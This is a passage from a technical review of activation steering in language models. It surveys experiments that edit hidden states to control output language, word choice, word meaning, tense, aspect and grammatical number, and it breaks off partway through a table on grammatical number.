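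The paper tests steering on Gemma-2-2B with 30 features. A larger model rated each output from 0 to 3 for the presence of the concept and, separately, for coherence. Across nine steering strengths from 10 to 15,000, the new features gave a better trade-off between the two scores than features from existing autoencoders, including the best public one for this model. Steering with a feature for medical case reports kept the text medical and readable at a strength where the rival feature produced a long run of digits. Bhalla and colleagues argue that the new features suit steering because they are trained to stay active over a sequence, which is how steering activates them.

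The explanation is plausible, but the test is narrow. The steered features concern topics such as vaccines, court cases and patents, not grammatical forms, so it is not yet known whether the low-level features can steer grammar. The paper attributes the gain to high-level features, yet seven of those it lists are numbered outside the first 20 percent, which makes them low-level under its own numbering. It also compares autoencoders only with each other, although Wu and colleagues had found that ordinary autoencoder features steered worse than a difference of means.

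Both autoencoders recovered topic and part of speech from a single middle layer in each model. This is hard to reconcile with any method that assigns grammar to one layer and meaning to another.

### A causal map of layers

The most detailed experiment on the order of layers in models that generate text concerns the choice of output language. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied translation because it holds content fixed while the language varies. Output language determines both vocabulary and grammar, so it is not one of the three levels, but it is easy to check.

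The researchers used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. They took passages that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the state at the last token of the good prompt into the bad one, one layer at a time. To find out what the copied state carried, they compared it with the state from a different passage and with an average over many passages. In a fourth condition, they added the difference between the average good and bad states, which is difference-of-means steering at strength 1.

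In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, edits before layer 15 had almost no effect. By layer 16, all four edits switched the output to English about equally well, whichever passage the state came from. So at that layer the last token carries a general push towards English but no measurable trace of the specific passage. At layer 17, the state from the right passage began to do better than the others.

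A reading test with four answer options showed the second step more sharply. Copying the state from a version of the question that the model had answered correctly in another language gave 22 percent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 percent at layer 17. A state from a different question never did much better than chance. Particular languages other than English emerged later still, and the order was the same in two more models:

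| First layer at which the edit has this effect | Gemma-3-4B (34 layers) | Qwen3.5-9B (32 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output switches to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content carries over | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Output switches to a closely related language | 24 | 28 | 24 |

In Llama the change to English built up over several layers, so its first two stages are less distinct. Even so, the map is less simple than the progression from surface to meaning that researchers found in BERT. A model that generates text has to turn meaning back into words, and here the form of the output is set seven to ten layers after the content.

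The experiment also shows that how well a distinction can be read from hidden states does not reliably predict whether editing them will change the output. Qian and Scherrer used a sparse autoencoder to measure how much of the difference between good and bad states the 50 most relevant features could account for. For pairs of sister languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk, these features accounted for 91 to 95 percent of the difference at layers 24 and 25, but none of them changed the output language. Copying the entire hidden state produced the intended sister language in only 6 to 7 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 3 percent without an edit, so poorly chosen features cannot explain the failure. Layer 24 was not too late for every edit, because switches to English still worked there.

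A search limited to clearly labelled features would have missed a direction that switches output to English. Adding the same vector for every passage was enough to cause the switch, but at layer 15 the top 50 features accounted for only 48 percent of that vector. Edits to features that the researchers had checked by hand left the share of English output at 0 to 5 percent, while most of the edits with full vectors raised it to between 76 and 97 percent.

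These results apply to a single vector at the last token of the prompt. Qian and Scherrer acknowledge that the decision between Swedish and Nynorsk may depend on other tokens, or on several layers together. Each state in the table was also copied into the same layer it came from, so a failure at layer 10 may only mean that the state there did not yet contain the signal. A vector taken from layer 16 might still work if added at layer 10.

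### Single neurons as steering vectors

A neuron is one unit inside the feed-forward part of a layer. It computes a number from the hidden state, its activation, and multiplies a fixed vector by that number. The feed-forward part adds up the results:

$$\Delta_{\text{feed-forward}} = \sum_i a_i w_i$$

Each neuron's output is thus a small steering edit within the model, with $w_i$ as the vector and $a_i$ as the strength. For years researchers avoided single neurons because many respond to unrelated inputs, but several recent studies have returned to them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons were sparse and predictable and could be described concisely, though one of their examples, a neuron for Colorado, occasionally responds to tornadoes.

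In an Anthropic test from November 2026, Shone and Dunlap used neurons in open-weight models as steering vectors (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). They chose each neuron by looking at the passages that activate it, automated descriptions of it, and what it adds to the output, which required no labelled examples or further training. The neurons' output vectors steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Probes showed roughly the reverse pattern in Wu and colleagues' comparison.

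The reason may lie in whether one looks at a neuron's inputs or its output. The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), describes a neuron in layer 28 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that adds the name "John" both in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in an unrelated question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs look unrelated, and an automated description of when it is active does not mention "John", but its output is a specific word. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

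They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the vectors kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This makes it more plausible that a vector found at one layer can work at another.

Grammar seems to involve more units than a name does. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that about 100 neurons, a small fraction of a model's total, were enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. There is no comparable count for discourse. A neuron that changes a model's behaviour might do so through a few characteristic words, and a general steering score would not distinguish this from a change in discourse.

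A direction may not have one fixed meaning, even at a given layer. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so ordinary steering vectors may have more consistent effects. Still, Hewitt, who co-invented the 2019 syntax probe, now advises researchers to evaluate each intervention directly and not to rely on how easily they can read a property.

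### Choosing where to edit

Probes can still help narrow the search, because running them at every layer takes little compute. Choosing where to edit requires trial edits at several layers and token positions, with a check of the generated text each time. For example, tense is readable from early layers, but those layers are not necessarily the best place to change it. Methods that choose a layer from the geometry of the steering vectors also need this check of the generated text.

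The map of translation is also a reason to check the token position before giving up on a layer. At layer 24 of Gemma, the same kind of edit could switch the output to English but hardly ever from Nynorsk to Swedish, so moving the edit to another layer is only one option. There is less evidence for discourse targets, since neither the topic labels nor the language switches test whether a model warns, concedes or builds an argument. Anyone steering towards these behaviours has to search the layers using the target behaviour itself.

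## Steering word choice and word meaning

People edit hidden states at the word level for three purposes. The first is to make a particular word, such as "bank", appear in a reply or to keep it out. The second is to make the model write "bank" where it would otherwise have written "treasury". The third is to change what the model takes a word in the prompt to stand for, so that, for example, it continues a story about John as if he played the oboe.

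Each purpose needs its own test. A text search shows whether a word appeared. Replacing "treasury" with "bank" counts as a success only if the context favoured "treasury" before the edit, since otherwise the model might have written "bank" anyway. Editing the representation of John doesn't change his name in the text, so the test is what the model goes on to write about him.

### Making a word appear or stay out

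Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, built a separate vector for each word they wanted a model to include. They took 20 requests and wrote each one with and without an instruction to use the word. The vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two versions at the last token. The requests need not relate to the word, so a user can make a vector for a new word on the spot.

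They rescaled the vector to length one, giving $u$, and based the steering strength on how far the hidden state already pointed along it:

$$\alpha = \bar{z} - h \cdot u$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the average of $h \cdot u$ over prompts that contain the instruction. If that average is 60 and the current state's value is 12, the edit adds 48. This was sometimes too weak for single words, partly because the average included prompts on which the model had ignored the instruction. The researchers therefore tried several strengths between 40 and 120 and kept the one that produced the word most often without making the text repetitive.

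The test used Phi-3 Mini and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with 86 prompts for including a word and 117 for excluding one. Steering made the models include the word more often, whether or not the prompt also asked for it. Another model judged the quality of Phi-3's replies by answering yes-or-no questions, and steering lowered the share of favourable answers by about 0.03 at most.

Excluding a word was harder than including one. Stolfo and colleagues first built vectors from instructions to avoid the word, then multiplied them by the output table to see which tokens scored highest. The vector for avoiding "fish" gave its highest scores to "fish". This did not happen with every word, and the vector for avoiding "adult" gave high scores to "youth" and "children". Still, subtracting the inclusion vector worked better overall. In one case the prompt asked for the steps of a procedure and banned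 the word "step". The unsteered model still wrote "By following these steps", while the steered one wrote "By following this comprehensive guide". Subtracting more of the vector kept the banned word out more often but gradually lowered the quality of the answers.

Telling a model to avoid a word can fail, perhaps partly because the instruction has to name the word. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 2,500 prompts that each had one natural answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and banned that answer. The model used the banned word in 5 percent of samples when the word's probability without the ban was below 0.2, and in 44 percent when it was 0.8 or more. The ban raised the word's probability on 27 percent of the prompts where the ban failed and 13 percent of those where it worked.

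Naming a word can backfire, but most bans fail because they lower the word's probability too little. Among the words the model was most inclined to use, the ban cut the probability by 0.90 where it worked and by 0.19 where it failed. Successful and failed bans diverged in the last six of the model's 28 layers. Stolfo and colleagues also edited late layers for single words but did not try early ones.

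A more direct way to force a word is to edit its score in the middle of the network. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) did this with the logit lens, which gives every token a provisional score by multiplying a hidden state by the output table, as if the model had no layers left. They raised the score of a word such as "yoga" above all the others, then converted the scores back into a hidden state with an approximate inverse of the table.

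The experiments tested ten words and phrases on 210 open-ended prompts in four models of up to 8 billion parameters. Steering with the logit lens produced the target word in about half of the outputs and kept the text nearly as coherent as it was without steering. A version with a learned correction reached about 60 percent. Differences of means, probes and sparse autoencoder features generally did worse at the same level of coherence, even though the probes had detected every topic perfectly. Asking for the word in the prompt worked better than any of these edits.

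At a suitable steering strength, a Gemma model planning a vacation mentioned yoga retreats in Costa Rica. When the strength was slightly higher, it gave "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga" as its favourite song.

### Replacing one word with another

Wang and colleagues' AutoLexSteer is designed to replace one word with another. For each of 15 common target nouns, it first finds source words, which a model might write instead of the target. It looks up the target's neighbours in WordNet, a database of word senses and the links between them. OpenAI's GPT-4o then keeps those that belong to the same domain as the target, are not synonyms of it, and could confuse someone guessing it from clues. For "bank", these include "treasury", "lender" and "brokerage".

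GPT-4o next writes 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words. The two lists in each pair share clues that fit both words, such as "money", and differ in clues that fit only one, such as "teller" for "bank". Four filters then cut these to about 130 pairs. Wang and colleagues tested the filters by removing one at a time. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B when the context already suggests the target word. The full method scores 1.28 out of 2 in this setting and raises perplexity by 0.19. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so a rise suggests less natural writing.

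| Filter | What it removes | Score without it | Perplexity rise without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word check | Lists that give the answer away, use vague clues such as "thing", or differ in length | 1.18 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o check | Lists that leave the shared domain or whose clues fit the wrong word | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| Probe check | Lists that a probe cannot tell apart well enough from the model's hidden states | 0.84 | 0.34 |
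| Duplicate check | Near-copies of other lists | 1.26 | 0.20 |

The probe check matters most because a clue list can look sensible to a person and to GPT-4o without producing a clear difference inside the model being steered. Including these lists in the average weakens the vector.

To make the vector, Wang and colleagues ask the model to guess the word from each remaining list and record the hidden state at the last token, just before it answers. They then take the difference between the mean "bank" state and the mean "treasury" state. For each model, they use the same layer and strength for every word: layer 11 and strength 1.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, and layer 8 and strength 1.3 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The exact settings are uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives Llama's best values as layer 9 and strength 2.0.

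The models then complete unfinished sentences of three kinds, with 50 of each kind for each of the 15 word pairs. "After comparing loan offers, they visited the" suggests "bank", "The government moved public reserves to the" suggests "treasury", and "She booked a routine vaccine appointment at the local" suggests neither. GPT-4o compares the steered and unsteered completions and gives 0 for no shift towards the target, 1 for a partial shift and 2 for a clear one. It is instructed not to reward a completion merely for mentioning the word. Its judgement of whether there was any shift matched that of the majority of three human annotators on 87 percent of 200 completions.

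These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B, with a simpler vector for comparison:

| The sentence so far suggests | Score, clue vector | Perplexity rise, clue vector | Score, embedding difference | Perplexity rise, embedding difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target word | 1.28 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 2.17 |
| The source word | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.71 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 1.42 |

Only the 0.66 score tests whether the vector can replace the source word. The higher score of 1.28 comes from sentences chosen because a model completed them with the target word in at least 60 percent of trial runs without steering. An average of 0.66 could mean that a third of the attempts succeeded clearly and the rest failed, or that two thirds succeeded partially. Either way, the vector often fails to replace the source word cleanly. The tables of word scores also don't include results without steering,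 so it is unclear how much of any score is due to the edit.

The vector is good at leaving unrelated text alone. The score there was 0.18 and perplexity rose only slightly, so the edit for "bank" rarely makes the model mention banks in a sentence about vaccines. Results on Qwen were similar, at 1.18, 0.61 and 0.17.

The scores also vary by word. On sentences that suggested the source word, "negligence" had the highest score of all, 0.94, while "bank" scored 0.88 and "ambiguity" 0.44. Wang and colleagues found that the model's hidden states separated the clue lists for concrete nouns better than those for abstract ones, but steering did not always work better on concrete nouns. "Machine" scored 0.56, less than the abstract noun "negligence".

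A vector built from one source word also works only for a narrow range of words. The vector from "treasury" to "bank" worked on sentences that led to "treasury", but when the model had been about to write "lender", steering produced some other related word instead of "bank". Averaging the vectors from five source words raised the replacement score to 0.79. The averaged vector also scored 0.59 on related words that were not used to build it, while the score on unrelated text rose only to 0.23. The five vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities of about 0.3 to 0.4, so the change needed to produce "bank" depends on which word the model was going to write.

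### Steering a sense and forcing a string

The embedding difference in the table is a simpler alternative to the clue vector. It uses input embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Wang and colleagues subtracted the source word's embedding from the target word's, rescaled the result to the length of the clue vector, and added it at the same layer with the same strength. They had tuned those settings for the clue vector, but tuning them separately for the embedding difference did not help much.

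In one completion, steered from "treasury" to "bank" using input embeddings, the model wrote that the government moved public reserves to the "bank of the river, away from the rising flood". The edit produced the intended word but with the wrong meaning. An input embedding is the same whether the text is about rivers or deposits, because the model has not yet processed the context. It also comes from the start of the network and may not mean the same thing at layer 11. The clue vector can include the financial meaning because it comes from states the model computed after processing words like "money" and "teller".

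The embedding difference also scored about the same whether the sentence suggested the source word or something unrelated, so it pushed towards the target largely regardless of context.

Some edits behave this way by construction. Suppose someone adds a steering vector right before the output. Leaving out normalisation, the score of word $w$, with output vector $e_w$, becomes

$$(h + \alpha v) \cdot e_w = h \cdot e_w + \alpha\,(v \cdot e_w)$$

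The last term does not contain $h$, so each word's bonus or penalty is the same in every context. In the worked example of "The dog", each unit of strength of the past-tense vector adds 2 to the score of "barked", adds 3 to "ago" and subtracts 1 from "barks". Such an edit amounts to a list of encouraged and discouraged words. An edit at an earlier layer can have different effects in different contexts, because the remaining layers combine it with the context.

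LM-Steer, an earlier method, makes the bonus depend on context even at the output. Han, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, replaced each word's output vector $e_w$ with $e_w + \epsilon W e_w$, where $W$ is a learned matrix and $\epsilon$ sets the strength. The score becomes

$$h \cdot e_w + \epsilon\, (h \cdot W e_w)$$

and now the bonus contains $h$. Suppose $W$ only multiplies the third number of the hidden state by the first number of the word's output vector. After "The dog", whose hidden state is (0, 1, 2), "barked" gains $2\epsilon$ and "barks" loses $2\epsilon$. In a context whose third number is 0, neither changes. To train $W$, Han and colleagues raised the probability of texts with the desired style at a positive $\epsilon$ and of texts with the opposite style at a negative one. Changing the output vectors in this way has the same effect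 on the scores as multiplying the last hidden state by a matrix, so LM-Steer is closely related to the edits in the rest of this section, although its targets are styles and not single words.

Han and colleagues compared LM-Steer with a learned list of fixed bonuses and penalties for words, which they call a soft blacklist. With GPT-2 Large, the list reduced toxicity almost as much as LM-Steer did, so most of the reduction apparently comes from avoiding certain words. On a scale where 1 is the worst, the most toxic of 25 continuations scored 0.27 on average with the list and 0.25 with LM-Steer. The list's output also had lower perplexity.

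The gap was wider when the prompt's sentiment was the opposite of the target. From negative prompts, LM-Steer made 41 percent of continuations positive, compared with 26 percent for the list. From neutral prompts, the figures were 91 and 86 percent. As with "treasury" and "bank", a crude edit looks better than it is when the test uses a context that already permits the target.

Steering across languages also suggests that a vector can hold a meaning. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) describes steering Llama-3 with the difference between the vectors for two English words, such as "Good" and "Bad", while the model wrote in Spanish or Chinese. This changed the sentiment of the text about as well as using words from the same language as the text. Only raising the scores of particular English strings could not have had this effect. However, good and bad are very broad meanings, so the result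 may not hold for the senses of a noun.

A word's string and its topic also seem to have separate directions. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues found that edits made with autoencoder features were almost at right angles to logit-lens edits for the same word, even when both made the word appear. They suspect that logit-lens directions correspond to the next token, while autoencoder features represent text already in the context.

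Multiple-choice questions can separate meaning from form more cleanly. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) keeps a steering vector fixed and changes how the answers are labelled. If the vector represents an answer's meaning, its effect should follow that answer to its new label. Effects that followed the answer's original index emerged at late layers, but the balance between index and meaning varied with the model and the task. A similar test for "bank" would apply the financial vector to sentences about rivers. If "bank" became just as likely there, the vector would be promoting the string "bank" rather than its financial meaning.

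### Changing what a word in the prompt stands for

REMEDI edits the hidden state of a word the model has already read. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, illustrate it with the prompt "John went to work at" and the attribute "plays the oboe". After the edit, the model should continue with something like "the concert hall". The method changes one token at one layer:

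$$h'_{\text{John}} = h_{\text{John}} + W h_{\text{attribute}} + b$$

Here $h_{\text{attribute}}$ is the average hidden state of the text that states the attribute. The matrix $W$ and vector $b$ convert it into a vector that is added to the name's hidden state. Once trained, $W$ and $b$ work for new names and attributes, so nobody has to collect contrasting texts for each attribute.

Hernandez and colleagues did not train $W$ and $b$ as a probe, since a readable property may not be steerable. Training instead runs the edited model and minimises

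$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{new}) + \lambda_1 \log p(\text{old}) + \lambda_2 D$$

The first term rewards the completion that fits the new attribute, such as "the concert hall". The second penalises the completion the model would have given before. $D$ measures how much the edit changes the model's predictions between the name and the completion. Keeping $D$ small stops the edit from making the model write "the concert hall" everywhere. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the terms.

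Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a sentence from a person's biography and had it rank 28 occupations. It ranked the correct one first 55 percent of the time. Adding the information from the same sentence to the hidden representation of the person's name raised this to 71 percent, so the unedited model often failed to use the relevant fact in its prompt. Without the biography in the prompt, the edit raised accuracy from 5 to 66 percent.

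REMEDI can also insert false facts about well-known entities, such as that the soccer player Megan Rapinoe plays tennis. The edited model gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one in 98 percent of cases, compared with 80 percent when the prompt stated the new fact instead. Predictions about similar entities did not change, because the edit affects only the mention it is applied to. ROME, a method that edits the model's weights, changed about 21 percent of these predictions.

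REMEDI changed the model's descriptions of entities more than the new facts required. Hernandez and colleagues compared descriptions from before and after each edit on a measure of shared wording, and the similarity was 25 with REMEDI and 41 when the fact was in the prompt. After an edit that gave the mathematician Leonhard Euler a career in opera, GPT-J wrote that he was born in Venice and studied in Rome. This could count as damage, since the real Euler was Swiss, but it is also a reasonable guess about an opera composer. It suggests that the edit changed the model's broader picture of Euler as well as making the word "opera" more likely.

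Steering can also change how a model reads an ordinary word. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) studies scalar words such as "some", which logically allows "all" but people often take to mean "not all". Four models rarely favoured readings like "not all" without steering, but did so much more often when steered. The increase was smaller when the steering strength was graded than when it was uniform.

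A closer successor to REMEDI changes a word's associations. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built vectors for 32 scales, such as ugly to beautiful, by averaging the differences within ten pairs of antonyms. They then asked Llama models which end of a scale they associated more with a word such as "piano", while adding a vector only at that word's tokens. The edit can affect the answer only through attention to those tokens, so it cannot work by directly raising the score of "beautiful".

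Steering did change the answers, but seldom on one scale alone. Pushing "piano" towards beautiful also pushed it towards soft, and the side effect generally grew with the cosine similarity between the two scales' vectors. People's ratings of words on these scales are correlated in much the same way. Both the intended effects and the side effects were much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 3-billion-parameter one. Kozlowski and Boutyline think this is because the larger model is harder to steer, not because it keeps the scales more separate. They used the same relative strength for both models, so a stronger edit to the larger one might narrow the gap.

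## Steering grammatical form

A steering vector for "bank" only has to make one word more likely, but a vector for the past tense has to produce "barked", "went" or "was", depending on the verb the model was going to write, without changing the rest of the sentence. Most experiments on grammar target forms that appear in one or two words, such as tense or number. Few test patterns that span a whole sentence, such as the passive or the order of clauses.

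### Early edits of syntax

Early experiments edited BERT's hidden states to test whether it used grammatical information, not to control text. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) gave BERT sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The missing verb should agree with "skater" because it lies outside the relative clause "the officers love". If BERT uses the clause boundary to choose the verb, editing the hidden state to represent the gap as inside the clause should make "are" more likely.

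To build such a state, they trained linear classifiers to tell words inside relative clauses from words outside them. They kept eight classifiers, whose directions are all at right angles to each other. Let $h_i$ be the part of the hidden state along direction $i$, and $h_N$ the part that lies along none of them. The edited state is

$$h' = h_N + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{8} s_i h_i$$

Each $s_i$ is 1 or −1, whichever makes classifier $i$ place the word inside the clause, and $\alpha$ is 4. The training sentences were all in the past tense, where most English verbs have the same form in the singular and the plural, so the directions were unlikely to encode grammatical number.

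The classifiers could detect the clause boundary at every layer, but only edits to the middle layers changed the verb as English grammar predicts. In the 12-layer BERT, directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, which suggests that the model treats them as one category.

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used sentences with two valid parse trees, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing verb is "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. They adjusted BERT's hidden states by gradient descent until a syntax probe decoded the chosen tree from them. In a BERT trained to fill gaps, the probabilities of "was" and "were" shifted with the tree. A BERT trained further to answer questions did not use the edited syntax in its answers, even though probes could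 decode syntax well from its hidden states.

In both experiments, BERT chose one word in an otherwise fixed sentence. A model that generates the whole sentence can also change the words around the verb.

### Directions for tense and aspect

Klerings and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on grammar in generated text. English combines three tenses with four aspects (simple, progressive, perfect and perfect progressive), which gives twelve forms, from "she drives" to "she will have been driving". The researchers collected 1,543 sentences that each contain a single form, some from an annotated corpus and others written by GPT-4o to fill out the rare forms. They then computed a direction for each tense and each aspect in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

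Their method is a variant of linear discriminant analysis. Unlike a difference of means, it takes account of how much the hidden states vary within a class. Let $\mu_w$ be the average hidden state of sentences with form $w$, and $\Sigma_w$ their covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. The direction is

$$d_w = \frac{\Sigma_w^{\dagger}\,\mu_w}{\lVert \Sigma_w^{\dagger}\,\mu_w \rVert}$$

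The symbol † stands for the pseudo-inverse, which here works like dividing by the variance. Suppose that hidden states have two numbers that vary independently, and that those of past-tense sentences average (4, 2) with variances of 4 and 1. Dividing gives (1, 2). The first number is larger on average, but the direction leans towards the second because past-tense sentences are more alike in it. For comparisons between forms, Klerings and colleagues also scale the direction by how far the average points along it:

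$$\ell_w = (d_w \cdot \mu_w)\, d_w$$

In the example this gives (1.6, 3.2).

To compare tense with aspect, they subtracted the past vector from the future vector, and the perfect vector from the progressive vector. The two differences were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.02. Over all such pairs of contrasts, at the layers where steering worked best, the average similarity was 0.045 in Llama and 0.118 in Qwen.

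Klerings and colleagues conclude that the models largely encode tense and aspect in independent subspaces. The similarity figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Llama's hidden states have 4,096 entries, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a similarity within about 0.016 of zero. Even if the directions are unrelated, later layers can mix the two properties when computing the next word.

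### How well the edits work

Klerings and colleagues tested the directions on three tasks. In the free task, 83 prompts such as "Generate a single sentence:" let the model write anything. In the repetition task, the prompt showed two sentences, each followed by an exact copy, and the model had to copy a third. In the translation task, the examples changed the verb form, such as from "I have been walking" to "I have walked", and the model had to make the same change in a new sentence. The last two tasks are harder because the edit conflicts with the examples. For example, it may steer the model towards the future tense when the model should copy "I jumped into the lake".

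They tried three edits. With $t$ for the target form's direction and $s$ for that of the current form, both of length one, the edited state is one of these:

$$h+\alpha t \qquad\quad h+\alpha t-\alpha s \qquad\quad h+\alpha t-(h\cdot s)\,s$$

They scored the outputs on four measures. If $S$ is the set of outputs in which the probe finds the target, $S_F$ the part of $S$ in which the other property stays the same, $D$ the set of degenerate outputs and $N$ the number of tests, then

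$$\text{success}=\frac{|S|}{N}\qquad \text{degenerate rate}=\frac{|D|}{N}\qquad \text{efficacy}=\frac{|S\setminus D|}{N}\qquad \text{selectivity}=\frac{|S_F\setminus D|}{N}$$

In the free task, efficacy for tense was 94 percent in Llama and 96 percent in Qwen. For aspect, it was 66 percent in Llama and 51 percent in Qwen. In the two tasks with examples, the best result was 73 percent, for tense in Qwen, and the worst was 18 percent, for aspect in both models. All figures are for the best layer and steering strength that a search found for each task.

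The free task probably overstates how well the method works, because the model may have been about to use the target tense anyway. Klerings and colleagues excluded sentences already in the target form from the other two tasks, so the lower figures there are better evidence of how often an edit can override a form that the context calls for. Those figures don't explain why aspect is harder. It may be because an aspect often needs two matching words, such as "has" and "driven", so the edit has to succeed twice.

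Selectivity averaged below 50 percent, but this figure understates how often successful edits were selective. The measure counts only successful edits but divides by all tests, so it can never exceed efficacy. If 60 of 100 edits succeed and 45 of those leave aspect unchanged, selectivity is 45 percent, although three quarters of the successful edits did so. This definition also guarantees some of the correlation between efficacy and selectivity that Klerings and colleagues report.

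Subtracting the current form's direction usually lowered steering performance, by 4 percent on average in Llama and 12.5 percent in Qwen, and it also lowered selectivity. One likely reason is that subtraction can push the hidden state past neutral, which projection cannot do. Projection mostly avoided the loss.

When an edit works, it can change the targeted grammatical form and leave the rest of the sentence intact. In the translation task, steering Qwen towards the progressive changed "He has earned a six figure salary" to "He is earning a six figure salary".

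### Strength and depth

Steering required strengths between 5 and 25 in Llama and between 100 and 250 in Qwen. Every direction has length one, so the difference must come from the models. Qwen's hidden states are longer, so the same addition changes them proportionally less. In both models, the hidden states also get longer from layer to layer, and the part that encodes tense or aspect grows with them. If an edit fails when moved to a later layer at the same strength, the cause may therefore be insufficient strength rather than the layer itself.

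In Llama, steering worked best at layers 11 to 13 for tense and layers 14 to 19 for aspect. In Qwen, it worked best at layers 20 to 24 for both. Yet probes could identify both properties with scores above 0.9 from the embeddings that enter the first layer.

### What changes besides the verb

Steering towards the present tense gave these results in Llama:

| Prompt | Without steering | Steered towards the present |
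|---|---|---|
| Generate a single sentence: | The sun was setting over the ocean… | I am a 25-year-old woman who has been a vegetarian… |
| Output a random sentence: | The sun is shining brightly in the sky. | I am a 25-year-old man who is a student… |
| Generate one sentence: | The new policy will require all employees… | I am a 25-year-old woman who is a student… |

The middle row is the most informative because the sentence was already in the present tense. The edit had no tense to change, but it still replaced the sun with a student. Steering towards the future also changed the content, with two of the three prompts producing text about a new policy in all schools.

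None of the four measures detects this kind of change, because a fluent sentence about a student in the right tense counts as a success. Klerings and colleagues therefore also compared the steered and unsteered outputs with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Among successful edits, the average score was 0.56 in the free task, 0.69 in repetition and 0.77 in translation. The examples in the prompt evidently preserve more of the content. A low score matters less in the free task, because the prompt did not ask for a particular topic, but it shows that the vector changes more than tense.

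Perplexity rose only slightly in most settings, with some exceptions in the repetition task. When Klerings and colleagues steered Qwen towards a different grammatical aspect in the free task, its text became incoherent. Sampling words instead of always choosing the most likely one did not reliably help.

### When in the sentence to edit

The timing of the edit may explain some of these side effects. Besides having Llama copy "It is snowing", Klerings and colleagues varied the position of the edit on the translation task, where the examples turn past into present and the model should change "It was snowing" to "It is snowing":

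| Where they added the past-tense vector | Copying "It is snowing." | Putting "It was snowing." into the present |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. | It is snowing. |
| The last token of the prompt | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| The generated token before the verb ("It") | It was snowing. | It was snowing. |
| All the generated verb tokens | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
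| The last position at every generation step | It was a day… | It was a year… |

Only the edit just before the verb worked cleanly on both tasks. Editing the verb in the prompt changed the copy but not the translation, probably because the model needs the original verb's tense to copy a sentence but can ignore it when putting the sentence into the present.

In the last row, the vector successfully changes the tense but then disrupts the rest of the sentence. Once the model has written "It was", the verb is already in the past tense. But the vector is still applied at the next step, where it makes words that fit the past in some other way more likely, and the model writes "a" instead of "snowing". In the worked example of "The dog", "ago" became more likely than "barked" for much the same reason.

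Klerings and colleagues edited every generation step in their main experiments, including the free task. A better-timed edit might keep the high efficacy for tense and keep the text on topic more often, but the comparison of positions covers only two tenses and three sentences per task. Such timing is also hard to apply in free text because nobody knows whether the next word will be a verb until the model has written it. A program could monitor the model's probabilities and add the vector only when a verb is likely, but Klerings and colleagues leave such methods to future work.

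### Grammatical number

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov asked what makes a model produce "is" or "are". Using pairs of prompts such as "The man in the park" and "The men in the park", they edited sparse autoencoder features. Each edit gives a feature on "men" the value it has on "man", or vice versa, leaving everything else unchanged.

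They measured the effect on 367 verbs at once, because a feature that seems to favour "has" over "have" might really concern the perfect. For each verb they took the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of its singular and plural forms. They combined these into one score, $B$, which gives less weight to unlikely verbs. The strength of an edit from plural to singular is the share of the gap that it closes:

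$$\text{strength} = \frac{B_{\text{edited}} - B_{\text{plural}}}{B_{\text{singular}} - B_{\text{plural}}}$$

If $B$ is 2 for "The man in the park" and −1 for "The men in the park", an edit that raises the second score to 0.5 has a strength of 0.5.

These are the results for the most influential noun feature in each model. In the last two columns the noun stands directly before the verb, as "dog" does in "The man that the dog":

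| Model | Phrase between noun and verb: to singular | To plural | Nothing between: to singular | To plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
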